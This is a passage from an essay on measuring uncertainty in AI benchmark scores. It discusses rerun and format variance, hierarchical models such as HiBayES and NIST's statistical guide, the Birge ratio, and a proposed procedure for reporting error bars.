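Reruns have the same limit when language models rate how appropriately language learners express themselves. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that a prompt's effects on particular responses stay the same in every rerun, so agreement between reruns shows only how reliable the ratings are for that one prompt and model. For the AILuminate safety benchmark, Messing projected that three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost of one configuration. Five prompts, three judges and eight reruns would cost 120 times as much as one configuration and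 cut the standard error by only another 5 per cent.

New items may cost far more than new answers, especially if experts have to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs per item is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2\, c_{\text{item}}}{\sigma_b^2\, c_{\text{run}}}},$$

where $c_{\text{item}}$ is the cost of an item and $c_{\text{run}}$ the cost of one answer. In the example, an item that costs 50 times as much as an answer justifies five runs. Their formula does not include formats. If the choice of format matters, it is better to spread the five runs over several formats than to repeat one.

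A small variance component for differences between whole runs does not mean that individual answers were stable. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of item-level variance to these differences. But about a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, and that quarter includes answers that changed at random between runs.

The choice of components also determines which question a study can answer. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. It attributed 43 per cent of the variance in scores to the benchmark, 9 per cent to the contributor who submitted the model, 4 per cent to the model's architecture and 2 per cent to how its developers tuned it. Combinations of these accounted for most of the rest, and 15 per cent remained unexplained.

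Hardy and colleagues also estimated a general ability for each model, allowing for its size, tuning and contributor. When they ranked the models by this ability, only one model in the top 1 per cent of the leaderboard stayed there, although about 90 per cent stayed within the top tenth. They conclude that the leading positions are very sensitive to noise. I think this conclusion is too strong, because general ability is a different quantity from the average score, and closely matched models can change places when they are ranked by a different quantity.

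The variance shares cannot correct an error bar either. The analysis has one score per model and benchmark, with no reruns or alternative formats. Much of the contributor component probably reflects better training data or methods, which are real differences between models rather than measurement errors.

### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* estimates similar layers, but usually works with the probability of a right answer instead of the total score. This suits small benchmarks and scores near 0 or 100 per cent, where the normal curve fits badly. The model gives each task or benchmark its own success rate and assumes that these rates come from a common distribution. If a task or benchmark has few results, its estimate also draws on results from the others and moves towards the overall average.

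*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian version developed at the UK AI Security Institute and applies it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The estimated accuracy was 47 per cent for coding (95 per cent interval 44 to 49) and 84 per cent for reasoning (83 to 85). A plain average over all the items would be about 78 per cent, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains, and its interval spans both. An interval that wide is reasonable if the two domains are a sample of many, because two are very few to generalise from.

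The paper also says that the ordinary errors for each domain are much too narrow, but it compares one standard error with a 95 per cent interval, which is about four standard errors wide. By my calculation, ordinary 95 per cent intervals would be 44 to 50 for coding and 83 to 85 for reasoning, almost the same as the Bayesian ones. The hierarchical model changes the overall estimate and its error, but not the errors for large single benchmarks.

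Luettgau and colleagues found a clearer advantage on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants. In 11,650 attempts, four AI models mostly solved a given task either every time or never. A beta-binomial model predicted these results better than a binomial one, as in the earlier studies of competition mathematics and tool use. Luettgau and colleagues also conclude that two AI models perform equally well if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule needs care, because a very small experiment could satisfy it merely by having a wide interval.

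In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to such models, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all similar questions. Benchmark accuracy has only rerun error, while generalized accuracy also has item-sampling error. In tests of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, the usual error bar was too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. A hierarchical model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required extra assumptions about the data.

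NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, describes models that averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of reasoning questions, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". On Penguins, the models answered each question more consistently than on Formal Fallacies, but their performance varied more between questions. With equal numbers of questions, the usual error would be about the same for both sets, but the rerun error would be smaller for Penguins. Because of that smaller rerun error, a 2-point gap between two formats would be stronger evidence of a format effect on Penguins than on Formal Fallacies.

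### Whether the Birge ratio is still needed

A tester with complete data from a crossed experiment has little need for a Birge ratio and should use the fuller methods instead. The squared ratio for the format averages is essentially the $F$ statistic of an ordinary analysis of variance, and the fuller methods also estimate how format effects differ between items.

The data usually do not exist for other people's results. Anand audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four said whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. Only 46 to 67 per cent reported any uncertainty, depending on how the audit classified the papers. Item-level results are easier to find, and Stanford AIMS Lab has complete tables of them for 69 of the 84 benchmarks in its collection. But a table with one right-or-wrong entry per model and item cannot show how much the result would change in another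 run or format.

Anyone can calculate the Birge ratio for two leaderboards without access to the model. The calculation requires only the published scores and their errors, plus the number of items if the errors include item sampling.

The Birge ratio can also check fuller methods, such as hierarchical models, which estimate only the sources of variance that the analyst includes. The government institutes' joint analysis of cybersecurity tests, for example, had no term for differences between institutes. If several teams each fit a hierarchical model and their estimates differ by more than their error bars can explain, the models probably omit a source of variance.

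### A reporting procedure

Testers have no settled way to report these errors. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026, says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. The calculations above suggest the following procedure.

Before seeing any results, the tester should decide what the score is meant to describe and list the formats that count as equivalent. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* treats a prompt that adds a marking criterion as a different instrument. One unsuitable format can dominate the analysis. In Messing's MMLU experiment, a fifth prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7 to 70 per cent.

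Eight formats with two reruns each are a sensible starting point. In the 500-item example, this design has an 85 per cent chance of detecting the 1.5-point format effect. Five reruns per format would raise the chance to 98 per cent, but adding formats would do more to improve the estimate of $\tau$. If a benchmark is too expensive to run this many times, the tester should run one format at least twice and say that the error bar does not cover other formats. A tester who already knows $\tau$ from a similar model and benchmark can add it in quadrature to the usual error. For a single run in the example, this raises the error from 2.05 to 2.54 points.

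The main error bar should cover items, formats and reruns, because most readers want to know how the model would do on similar questions asked in other ways. The tester does not need a significant Birge ratio before including variation between formats. The standard deviation of the format averages, divided by the square root of the number of formats, already reflects whatever effect the formats have. Leaving out this effect because it is not significant would be risky, since a test with few formats can easily miss a real effect.

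A reader who combines published scores has no planned experiment and should be more cautious about enlarging errors. The reader should first convert each error to a rerun error and look for faults or differences in the set-ups. If the ratio still exceeds the limit for that number of scores, the reader can add $\tau$ to each rerun error in quadrature and recalculate the average. If all the scores use the same items, the reader should then add the item-sampling error once, after averaging.

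Separate scores are better than a wider error bar when a setting changes what the benchmark measures, when its effect has a known direction, or when users can choose the setting, as they can with a harness. For example, BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, has "complete" and "instruct" versions of the same items, and Stanford AIMS Lab warns that changing the prompt format changes the ability the benchmark measures.

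Languages are another example. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested four models on question answering in several languages. Depending on the model, the standard deviation of scores across languages was 5 to 12 points, while the typical error within a language was only 0.7 to 1.5 points. These figures imply Birge ratios of roughly 4 to 15. Someone who needs the model to work in Greek would learn little from an average across languages with a wide error bar.

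To let others repeat the test, a testing organisation should publish:

- the score of every run, with its format, harness version, grader, temperature and answer limit;
- the number of items, and whether every run used the same ones;
- the result of each item in each run, if the benchmark's security allows it;
- what each error bar includes, and whether it is a standard error or a 95 per cent interval;
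- the number of failed or skipped attempts, and how the harness scored them;
- every configuration the organisation tried, including those it left out of the average.

If there is room for only one extra number, it should be the fraction of items whose result changed between two identical runs, because a reader can calculate the rerun error from it.
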